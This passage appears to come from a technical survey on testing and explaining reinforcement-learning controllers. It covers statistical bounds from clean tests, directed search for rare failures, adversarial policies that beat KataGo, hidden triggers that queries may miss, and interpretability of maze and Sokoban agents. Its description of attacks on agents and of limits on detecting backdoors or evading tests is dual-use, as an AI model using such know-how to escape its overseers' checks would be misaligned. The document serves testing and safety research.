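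Studying explanations also takes attention. PolicyExplainer's users took 40 to 60 seconds on average to decide that they had understood one diagram. The invented compressor controller acts once a minute, so an operator who studied a diagram for every decision would have time for little else. The operator would have to learn beforehand how the agent usually behaves, and study detailed explanations only at a few important moments.

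### From game studies to trained operators

Students and online workers who watch games differ from operators in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Study participants have little time to learn. Half of Towers's participants finished the whole survey, which included four unfamiliar kinds of explanation, in about 14 minutes or less. Operators could practise for weeks, so they might learn to use displays that confused the online workers. In Huber's study, the few participants with advanced AI experience chose the better agent more often with saliency maps than without them. But each group had only four or five such participants, and knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of a plant.

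Operators' knowledge of their plant should help them judge whether an action is dangerous, but it may not help them predict an agent that behaves unlike a person. Most of Anderson's students had experience with strategy games, but their intuitions misled them when the agent made an unusual choice. Operators may have even stronger expectations about how a plant should run. Mishra and colleagues showed PolicyExplainer to three HIV researchers, using an agent that recommends drug treatments, but they collected the researchers' opinions and did not test their predictions.

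The successes may not carry over either. Olson's participants knew that one of two agents was faulty, whereas an operator usually has one agent and no such warning. The finding that ratings are a poor substitute for a test probably transfers best, since it has appeared with several tasks and types of explanation. Operators who regularly see whether their predictions were right may judge their own understanding better, but that also needs testing.

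A test with operators could use a simulator of their own plant. One group would study the explanation, while another would spend the same time watching ordinary rollouts. Both groups would then watch new rollouts that pause at chosen moments, and say what the agent will do next, what it will do over the following half hour, and how sure they are. Some pauses should come before rare actions and before actions an operator would not take. The tester could score the next-action predictions by balanced accuracy.

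In a separate part, the operators would be free to take over at any time. The tester would record how early they took over, how often they missed a real problem, and how often they stepped in unnecessarily. A simulator lets the tester check each intervention by rerunning the same situation without it. The agent should make mistakes about as rarely as in real operation, or the tester should at least correct the results for the difference.

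Such a test needs about 290 independent predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct. Ten operators making 30 predictions each would supply 300, but predictions by the same person are not independent, so more are needed. A plant with only a few operators could have each of them predict one controller's behaviour with explanations and another's without, with the explained controller varying between operators.

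## What a finite sample cannot show

An operator may predict an agent correctly in every test and still be surprised by it in use. The value of a perfect test record depends on how many states the tester sampled, how the tester drew them, and whether the agent and its surroundings stay the same afterwards.

### The bound from a clean test

Call a state a surprise if the agent's action there differs from the action that the explanation predicts. Suppose a surprise has probability p under the sampling distribution, and the tester draws n states independently. The chance of drawing no surprises is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

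(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They give it for samples of more than 30.

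After 3,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.1%. A controller that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so it could still produce about 17 surprises a day after a perfect test of 3,000 states. The tester needs about 52,000 clean samples to lower the bound to one surprise a day, and about 19 million to lower it to one a year. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

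If the test does contain surprises, the upper bound on p is the value at which that many or fewer would have a 5% chance of occurring. One surprise gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and two give 6.3/n. GS and colleagues use this calculation, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, to accept or reject sealed policies. They require 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes. One simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, and they rejected it because the bound was 5.1%.

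That bound includes a correction for repeated testing. GS and colleagues test each policy under nine noise settings, which gives nine chances of a misleadingly good result. They therefore allow each setting only a ninth of the total error. Without the correction, the car's bound would have been about 4.9% and it would have passed. The same correction applies to explanations. If a tester scores ten candidate rules on one sample and keeps a rule with no surprises, the 95% bound for that rule is 5.3/n.

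### Steps of a rollout are not separate samples

The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a rollout are nearly identical. At one decision every five seconds, 3,000 consecutive decisions cover just over four hours. If the tank was full and demand was low throughout, the tester has sampled roughly one situation 3,000 times.

*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, interprets the effective size of such a sample as the number of nearly independent blocks in it, which is n/m when n steps are divided into blocks of m. The block length depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to influence the system. According to *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), two observations are approximately independent only when several mixing times separate them.

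Suppose the compressed-air system has a mixing time of ten minutes and a block of three mixing times is long enough. Each block then lasts half an hour, or 360 decisions, and the four-hour log contains eight blocks. For a sample this small, the tester should use the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 31% on the share of half-hour blocks that contain a surprise.

The mixing time is itself an estimate. The PAC-Bayesian paper measures how quickly the correlation between rewards fades and cross-checks the result against features of the state. Neither measurement can detect a cycle longer than the log, so a week of data from June can't show how the factory runs in winter.

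Independent samples are easier to get with a simulator. GS and colleagues reset theirs before every episode, draw a new starting state and new noise, and count the whole episode as one sample. If a tester simulated 3,000 independent factory shifts and found no surprises, the bound would be one shift in 1,000.

Even a correct average can mislead if surprises share a cause. Suppose a sensor fails on one day in 1,000, and the controller then acts unexpectedly all day. The average is about 17 surprises a day, but the operator sees 999 quiet days and one with 17,280 surprises. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a hidden condition holds with probability r and every attempt succeeds whenever it holds. Two successes in a row then have probability r, whereas independent attempts would give r². If r is 1%, these probabilities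 are one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Their paper covers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task that has several stages. Evaluators start the agent at each stage, and a "clean sheet" means that it failed every time. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten tests at each. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the start, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that the risk of it completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can have the same confidence for only 10 attempts. A plant accident that requires four separate controller errors poses the same problem, since the risk depends on whether the plant recovers between them.

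### When the plant or the agent changes

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If no state is more than c times as likely in another distribution, the bound there is c × 3/n. There is no bound for a situation that could not occur in the sample. Suppose high demand with a full tank made up 0.01% of the minutes in the factory when the tester drew 3,000 clean samples. There is a 74% chance that the sample contained no such state. A new production line then raises the share to 5%, which is 500 times as much, so the bound grows from 0.1% to at least 50%. If the operator's rule is wrong in those states, they will see 864 surprises a day.

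GS and colleagues measured how much such a change can matter by testing one agent, with the same policy, under three conditions. The agent steered a simulated robot to a goal and failed in 2.9% of episodes. When they added noise to its actions, scaled to 10% of their range, it failed in 3.0%. When they also added noise of the same strength to its sensor readings, it failed in 68%.

In *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023) trained an agent to reach a goal in a square that extended 400 units in each direction. The agent reached the goal from every starting point they tried inside the square, but not when it started outside. The people around an agent can change too, like the pedestrians who stepped out in front of the driving agent described earlier.

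Retraining changes the policy, so the old record describes only the earlier version of the agent. When Xu and colleagues reran logged tests with the final version of their parking agent, 20 configurations that had previously passed failed, and rerunning only the old failures would have missed all of them.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests every updated policy separately before deployment. Each test collects trajectories in batches until an upper bound on the policy's safety cost falls below a limit or the data budget runs out. The guarantee holds even though the tester checks the results after each batch. The permitted error for each update also has to be small. If 20 unsafe updates each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Dividing a total error of 5% among the 20 tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but each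 test then needs about twice as many clean samples for the same bound.

### Searching for rare failures

Some serious failures are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with reasonable confidence that the car is worth using, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence would require 300 million miles without a crash.

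Uesato and colleagues searched for failures directly. An agent fails much more often early in training, so they used those episodes to train a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then sampled many possible starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

They tested it on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents per task.

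| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starts with the highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The directed search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one humanoid failure, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training took. On average, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the directed search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Replaying the starts that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one humanoid agent, replaying them found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts, though it still failed from others.

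A directed search deliberately samples difficult starts, so the share of failures it finds is not the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ [ p(xₜ) / q(xₜ) ] Cₜ,

where p(xₜ) is the normal probability of start xₜ, q(xₜ) is its probability in the search, and Cₜ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. If the search picks a low-pressure start 100 times as often as it normally occurs, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, this method took 15,000 episodes and random testing took 510,000.

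The correction works only if every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. The search also assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor would have no examples of it.

### Losing positions in Go

Researchers have found striking failures in programs that play Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained an opponent, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

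The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary loses to amateur players, so it had found a specific weakness instead of learning to play well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could copy it without a computer's help.

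KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training games were a huge sample from a narrow distribution. Two equally strong players with the same habits rarely reach the positions that the adversary aimed for.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already built the first by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, after which a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The third, a program built on a different kind of network, also lost to ring attacks. The new attacks did take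 more computation to find than attacks on the undefended program, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

Testing methods have made steadier progress. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use human knowledge of what makes a task hard, such as a high initial speed when balancing a pole. Their method spreads tests evenly over the possible starting conditions but tries the hard ones first. It took less than half the effort of random testing. That gain is small compared with Uesato and colleagues' results, but the method needs no training log, so the buyer of a sealed controller could use it. Xu and colleagues' learned simulator, which does use the log, also found more kinds of failure than competing methods did.

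*ProbTest* (2025) lets the tester choose a violation rate, then runs the program enough times to find a violation with at least 95% probability if the true rate is higher. In tests on reinforcement learning agents, it found a violation at least 99% of the time when the estimated rate was above the chosen rate. A directed search that finds no violations does not give this assurance, because its tests are not drawn from the distribution the agent will encounter.

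### Agents that remember

An agent's memory can also hide surprises from a test of single observations. Consider two new versions of the compressor controller. A has no memory. B follows the same rule, except that after a sudden drop in pressure it assumes a leak and leaves the second compressor off for ten minutes. If the tester clears the memory before every query, A and B give the same action for every observation. They differ only when an observation follows a particular history. At a demand of 8 and a pressure of 6.8 bar, their probabilities of choosing "on" are:

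| What happened in the previous ten minutes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Sudden drop in pressure | 1 | 0 |

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, defines equivalence in a way that takes this into account. A probe is an interaction that leaves the agent in some internal state h. The response R_π(p, o) is the average of the agent's action probabilities π(· | o, h) for observation o after probe p. For a set of probes P and a fixed observation o*, the distance between two policies is

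d(π₁, π₂) = the largest value, over all p in P, of Σₐ | R_π₁(p, o*)(a) − R_π₂(p, o*)(a) |.

Two policies are ε-equivalent relative to P at o* if this distance is at most ε. With steady pressure as the only probe, the distance between A and B is 0. Adding the pressure drop raises it to |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, the maximum. A claim that two controllers behave the same is therefore incomplete unless it lists the probes.

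Galozy also measures how much a single policy depends on its history, by comparing its responses to two probes. This dependence is 0 for A and 2 for B. He proves three results about what happens to it when engineers combine or retrain policies:

- Mixing two history-dependent policies can produce one that ignores history. Let C do the opposite of B in both rows of the table. A policy that picks B's or C's action with equal probability chooses "on" half the time in either case.
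- The dependence of a mixture is never greater than the weighted average of the dependence of its parts.
- Further training reduces the dependence under certain conditions. Suppose a rare situation makes up a share δ of training, and the common situation pushes the policy towards ignoring history with a strength of at least k. If the push from the rare situation is never stronger than L, a small training step reduces the dependence whenever δ < k/(k + L). With k = 1 and L = 4, this happens when δ is below 20%.

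To test the third result, Galozy trained small networks to remember one of two signals through a delay and then choose the matching action. The signals were equally common at first, and the dependence rose above 1.9. He then continued training with one signal in 98% of episodes. The reward on this mixture stayed close to the maximum, but the dependence fell to an average of about 1.4 over ten runs. The agents also did worse when the rare signal became the common one. When the common signal's share was 90%, the dependence fell only to 1.85. Larger networks did not prevent the decline.

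The task is artificial, but an operator could face the same problem. If leaks are rare in the data used for retraining, B might lose its learned response to them while its average reward stays the same. Repeating the pressure-drop probe after each retraining would reveal this. The probe would not cover every other history, since ten possible readings over ten steps already make ten billion sequences.

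### Many rules fit the same record

Even if the agent has no memory, a finite record of its decisions is never enough to identify its policy. If 100 states remain untested and the agent can choose "on" or "off" in each, about 10³⁰ policies fit the record perfectly. Most of them would be absurd, so testers usually pick the simplest, but the record doesn't guarantee that training produced a simple one.

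Sensible rules can also fit the same record. In the earlier example, the log contained no cases of high demand with a full tank, and a rule that used pressure fitted it as well as one that ignored pressure. A single query distinguished them, but this method works only if the tester has thought of both rules, and nobody can list all the rules that fit.

Testing every possible input would show what the policy does but not how the network computes it. Galozy points out that the same trajectories can come from different ways of processing information. An operator who only wants to predict the next action can ignore this difference as long as the different computations choose the same action in every state that occurs, but it matters when conditions change or someone retrains the network. A policy may also contain a hidden trigger that no practical number of queries would detect.

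### What testers can do about these limits

One response is to assume that the policy is smooth, so that each query also gives information about nearby inputs. Suppose the score for "on" exceeds the score for "off" by 0.5 at some pressure, and this difference changes by at most 10 per bar. The action then stays the same for 0.05 bar in either direction. Samples 0.1 bar apart with at least this margin would cover everything between them, so about 20 could cover the range from 6 to 8 bar. With nine inputs, the number of samples becomes unmanageable again. The tester also needs to know the scores and how fast they can change, which cannot be worked out from the actions alone.

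Real policies may not be smooth enough for sampled decisions to predict nearby ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* found directions in which small changes to the input destabilise the decisions of agents that play Atari games. Agents trained to be robust had different unstable directions, and their instability varied more over time. Lin and colleagues found that some failures form solid blocks in the space of starting conditions, while others are isolated points. Sampling nearby states helps to map the blocks but can easily miss the isolated points.

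Formal verification avoids sampling by proving a property for every state in a region, for example that the second compressor always runs below 6.5 bar when demand is above 5. In many networks, each hidden unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The network is then linear for any one pattern of active units, so software can check one pattern at a time. Ten hidden units have at most 1,024 patterns, while 128 have up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. The tester also needs the network's weights, which the buyer of a sealed controller does not have. Proving a claim about future pressure also requires a correct model of the plant.

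Monitoring an agent in use is one way to deal with changes in conditions. Yoshioka and Hashimoto add two networks that start out identical. One stays fixed, while training pushes the other's output away from the fixed network's output in states the agent learns from and back towards it in randomly generated states. The difference between the outputs, scaled from 0 to 1, indicates how familiar a state is. In their test, this score was high in the area where the agent had trained, and using it to switch between several trained agents improved performance. An operator could treat a low score as a signal to take over. But a high score doesn't show that the agent will act correctly, because it can have learned the wrong action in a familiar state. The method also has to run during training, so a buyer can't add it later. The buyer could still compare live readings with the range of states they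 tested, and log anything unexpected.

The operator can also restrict the agent to conditions in which it passed. GS and colleagues run 10,000 episodes at each combination of noise levels and approve those where the bound on the failure rate is at most 5%. The robot that failed in 68% of episodes with noisy sensors passed with action noise of up to 10% as long as its sensor readings were exact. The guarantee covers only the tested noise levels, and extending it to the levels in between requires another smoothness assumption. The operator also needs a way to detect when conditions leave the approved range, and something to take over when they do. For the compressors, that could be the factory's old controller.

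## How outside sampling compares with mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation identifies what particular parts of a network compute, and researchers test it by changing those parts. This requires full access to the network, so it is an alternative to sampling only for people who have that access, which the buyer of a sealed controller does not. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one agent both ways in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which allows a direct comparison.

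### The maze agent

The agent sees a picture of a whole maze and moves one square at a time. In an earlier project, Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

In such mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to nearly the same moves, so a log of training runs fits both rules. A tester has to move the cheese to tell them apart. When the researchers did this, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and headed for the corner in others. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

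In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. In the others, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a square, which we call the fork. The agent has no memory, so the picture alone determines how likely it is to turn each way.

### Predicting the choice from distances

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a fork and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

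Videos of the agent suggested that it went for the cheese more often when the cheese was close. The team therefore measured 11 features of each maze, mostly distances, and used them in a logistic regression. This method converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Fitting finds the weights b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The team also penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. They fitted each regression to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest.

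Six distances beat the constant guess when used alone, and the best of them reached 77.5%. All six together reached 84.1%, and three of them were enough for 82.4%:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps from the fork to the cheese | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese | −0.516 |
| Constant (b₀) | 1.355 |

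Weights of this size only make sense if each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. For a maze that is average in all three respects, z is then 1.355 and the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 79%. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, the chance drops to 49%.

The best of these regressions mispredicts about one choice in six. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the agent's policy is stochastic. Running each maze many times would show how many of these errors are due to chance.

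The agent missed the cheese in 28.6% of runs, and overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of those misses the regression predicted. An operator would most want to anticipate these runs, which include some where the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

### Separating causes from correlations

The effects of the distances are hard to separate because the distances rise and fall together. The number of steps from the fork to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance. Removing either one from the three-distance regression lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, but removing both lowers it to 77.3%. Closeness to the cheese therefore helps to predict the choice, but the data give little evidence about which kind of closeness matters.

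A common measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor,

VIF_j = 1 / (1 − R_j²),

where R_j² is the share of the variation in input j that the other inputs can predict. Values above 4 are a warning sign. In the six-distance regression, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square had a value of 108, so the other five distances could predict about 99% of its variation.

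When inputs are this similar, a weight can even have the wrong sign. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square had a negative weight when used alone, which makes sense if the agent prefers cheese near the corner. In the six-distance regression its weight was +1.142, which would mean the agent prefers cheese farther from the corner. The matching straight-line distance had a weight of −2.522. The two weights add up to −1.380, close to the −1.405 that the straight-line distance has in the smaller regression, so the larger regression had split one effect into two weights with opposite signs.

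Mini and colleagues refitted the six-distance regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three distances whose weights never changed sign. This is a sensible filter, but an input can have a stable weight without having any effect of its own.

To test for causes, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the fork to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first step towards the cheese instead of counting arrivals, because an agent that acts partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer path. An outside tester could run the same experiment by querying the agent repeatedly at the fork, so finding a cause does not always require access to the agent's internals.

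The evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork is weaker. Mazes that change only this distance are harder to make, and the few edits the team tried gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce accuracy. The team also fitted the three-distance regression to 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. The weights on the other two distances were negative in every network, but the weight on this one was zero in three networks and positive in a fourth.

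Straight-line distance to the cheese could be a clue to how the network works, because an agent that only planned the quickest route would count steps and ignore it. Mini and colleagues conclude in their main text that being visually close to the cheese makes the agent pursue it. They are more cautious in their appendix, which fits the evidence better.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process the picture in small overlapping patches. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that forms a coarse map of the maze. By moving the cheese and looking at these maps, the team found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese's position.

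A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does. To test whether the 11 channels affect the agent's behaviour, the team ran the network on one maze but replaced those channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

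In a test on 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore influence the choice, and the cheese's position accounts for much of that influence. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

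| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese had moved. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese channels changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the random channels did. The team may have picked channels that are unusually influential in general. The average also includes many corridor squares where the agent has only one sensible move, which makes all the changes look small.

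### Redirecting the agent with one number

If these channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, putting a false location in them should redirect the agent. The team set a single value in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in that layer unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. Their score for a target t steps away was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves,

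(π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t).

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the single change and 0.695 when the team changed one value in each of the 11 channels. These scores are not success rates, since an agent with a score of 0.647 for a target ten steps away has only a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking straight there. It may still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count that as success.

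Redirection worked best for targets near the path from the start to the top-right corner, and worked less well farther from that path and in larger mazes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either change to the activations. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-finding circuits that they did not identify.

The value +5.5 is also about nine times what channel 55 normally reaches at the cheese. Setting the channel that high shows that the rest of the network can respond to it, but not how much it contributes in an ordinary run. Swapping in values from real mazes tests that better, because the network actually produces those values.

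The team also tried to turn off the cheese's influence. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese at the start of a maze, and subtracted the difference throughout the run. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. But adding the difference did not make the agent pursue cheese more, and subtracting it worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The subtraction therefore seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location rather than remove a general desire for cheese.

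### The two studies side by side

| | Sampling from outside | Studying the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the choice in a new maze | 82% to 84% correct, against 71.4% for a constant guess | No accuracy reported |
| Identifying causes | Edited mazes show that a longer path to the cheese discourages the agent | Swapped activations show that 11 channels pass on the cheese's position |
| Changing behaviour | Move or hide the cheese | Change one or more activations, which redirects the agent less reliably than moving the cheese |
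| Cost | Thousands of runs and good guesses about which features matter | Access to the activations, special software and a search through 128 channels |
| Use by a non-specialist | Possible, since the distances are visible in the maze | Difficult without a specialist to interpret the channels |

The internal study does not predict the agent's choices better than the regression does, because it shows only that the channels encode the cheese's location, which anyone can see in the maze. Predicting whether the agent will go to the cheese or the corner would require knowing how later layers combine information about the two, and the researchers did not determine this.

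To check whether the channels contain anything useful for prediction, a tester could add their values at the fork to the regression and see whether accuracy on new mazes rises above 84.1%. If it did, the network would be using information that the six distances miss. If it did not, the remaining errors might be due to chance or to other parts of the network.

An operator who can run the agent can predict its choice in a particular maze by running it there repeatedly and counting how often it reaches the cheese, which requires neither study. The regression is more useful for choosing which mazes to worry about before anyone has run the agent in them.

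The regression is also easier to reuse. The team applied the same three distances to 13 networks. But nothing in training would make channel 55 track the cheese in another network, so someone would have to search each network again.

### Finding a plan in Sokoban

Internal methods might work better than the maze study suggests, since it covered only part of the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went much further with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

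Researchers first suspected that this type of network plans ahead because of how it behaved. It solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first picture ten times before it had to move, and it often paused before acting. Two earlier projects then used probes to look for a plan inside the network. A probe is a logistic regression like the one for the mazes, but with the network's activations as inputs. These probes could predict where the agent and the boxes would go.

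Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler description. The network has 96 channels that carry information from one step to the next, and each is a map of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some path channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, hold later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

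The team also worked out from the weights how the network builds its plan:

1. When a level appears, the first layers mark a few squares next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
2. Further weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
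4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the labels by erasing what selected channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

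In another test, they edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked in 99.7% of 10,000 cases, but this is a weak test of planning because those channels feed almost directly into the choice. Editing the channels that hold the boxes' paths is more informative, and its success rate was 86.3%. The rate was 53.2% for channels that hold only the agent's path, partly because they have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

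Edits based on the earlier probes worked less often, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The maze regression had the same problem with distances. Researchers with internal access still have to separate causes from correlations, but they can change more things when they test for causes.

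The Sokoban study also shows what a detailed mechanism can add to a behavioural record. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network finds short paths without comparing their lengths. It extends paths gradually and keeps whichever connects first, which is usually the shorter one. An outside observer might conclude that the agent does compare lengths, because it usually takes short paths and loses a small amount of reward with each step. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They also got it to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

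The explanation is still incomplete. The team could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Most of the analysis covers one network, though they found the same main features in four others.

### Whether internal access improves predictions

Taufeeque and colleagues show that the path channels predict future moves, but they do not compare these predictions with ones made from the visible board. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* made such a comparison, also in Sokoban. The researchers trained a second network to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One version of this network received the current state and action, and another also received information from inside the agent.

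The internal information for MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before each move, was the sequence of moves it had explored most. Using this information raised accuracy from 40% to 87% after training on 50,000 steps. The improvement was only moderate for an agent of the type Taufeeque and colleagues later studied, and for one that doesn't appear to plan.

MuZero's designers built it to produce an explicit plan, so reading the plan required no reverse-engineering. For the other two agents, the predictor received large arrays of unlabelled activations and had to learn what they meant. The moderate gain may have come from a hidden plan or just from a more convenient description of the board, and the study's results could not show which. Repeating the test with only the labelled path channels would show whether understanding the mechanism helps. The test is promising because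 those channels could be drawn on the board as arrows that an operator with no training in neural networks could follow.

Internal information did not help with every kind of prediction. In the same study, access to activations made no difference when predicting whether the two agents without explicit plans would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves. The square had no effect on reward, so those networks may have kept no information about it. An operator may likewise care about an event that the network did not need to represent to earn reward, and sampling can still measure how often that event happens.

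### How far full explanations can go

Both game-playing networks are small, and their channels are maps that a person can lay over the board. Complete explanations have been harder to reach for large language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that this has proven difficult. The team now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

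Neither team has given up on looking inside networks. Lindsey argues that this work is becoming more urgent because newer language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Anthropic's monitoring already includes tools that translate internal activity into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A compressor controller doesn't write down its reasoning, so its operator can't lose that source of information. But monitoring internal activity could also suit the controller, since a monitor only has to detect one important condition and doesn't have to explain the whole network.

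In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations, arguing that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons hard to interpret, but Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for this was misread. For example, an early image-recognition network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

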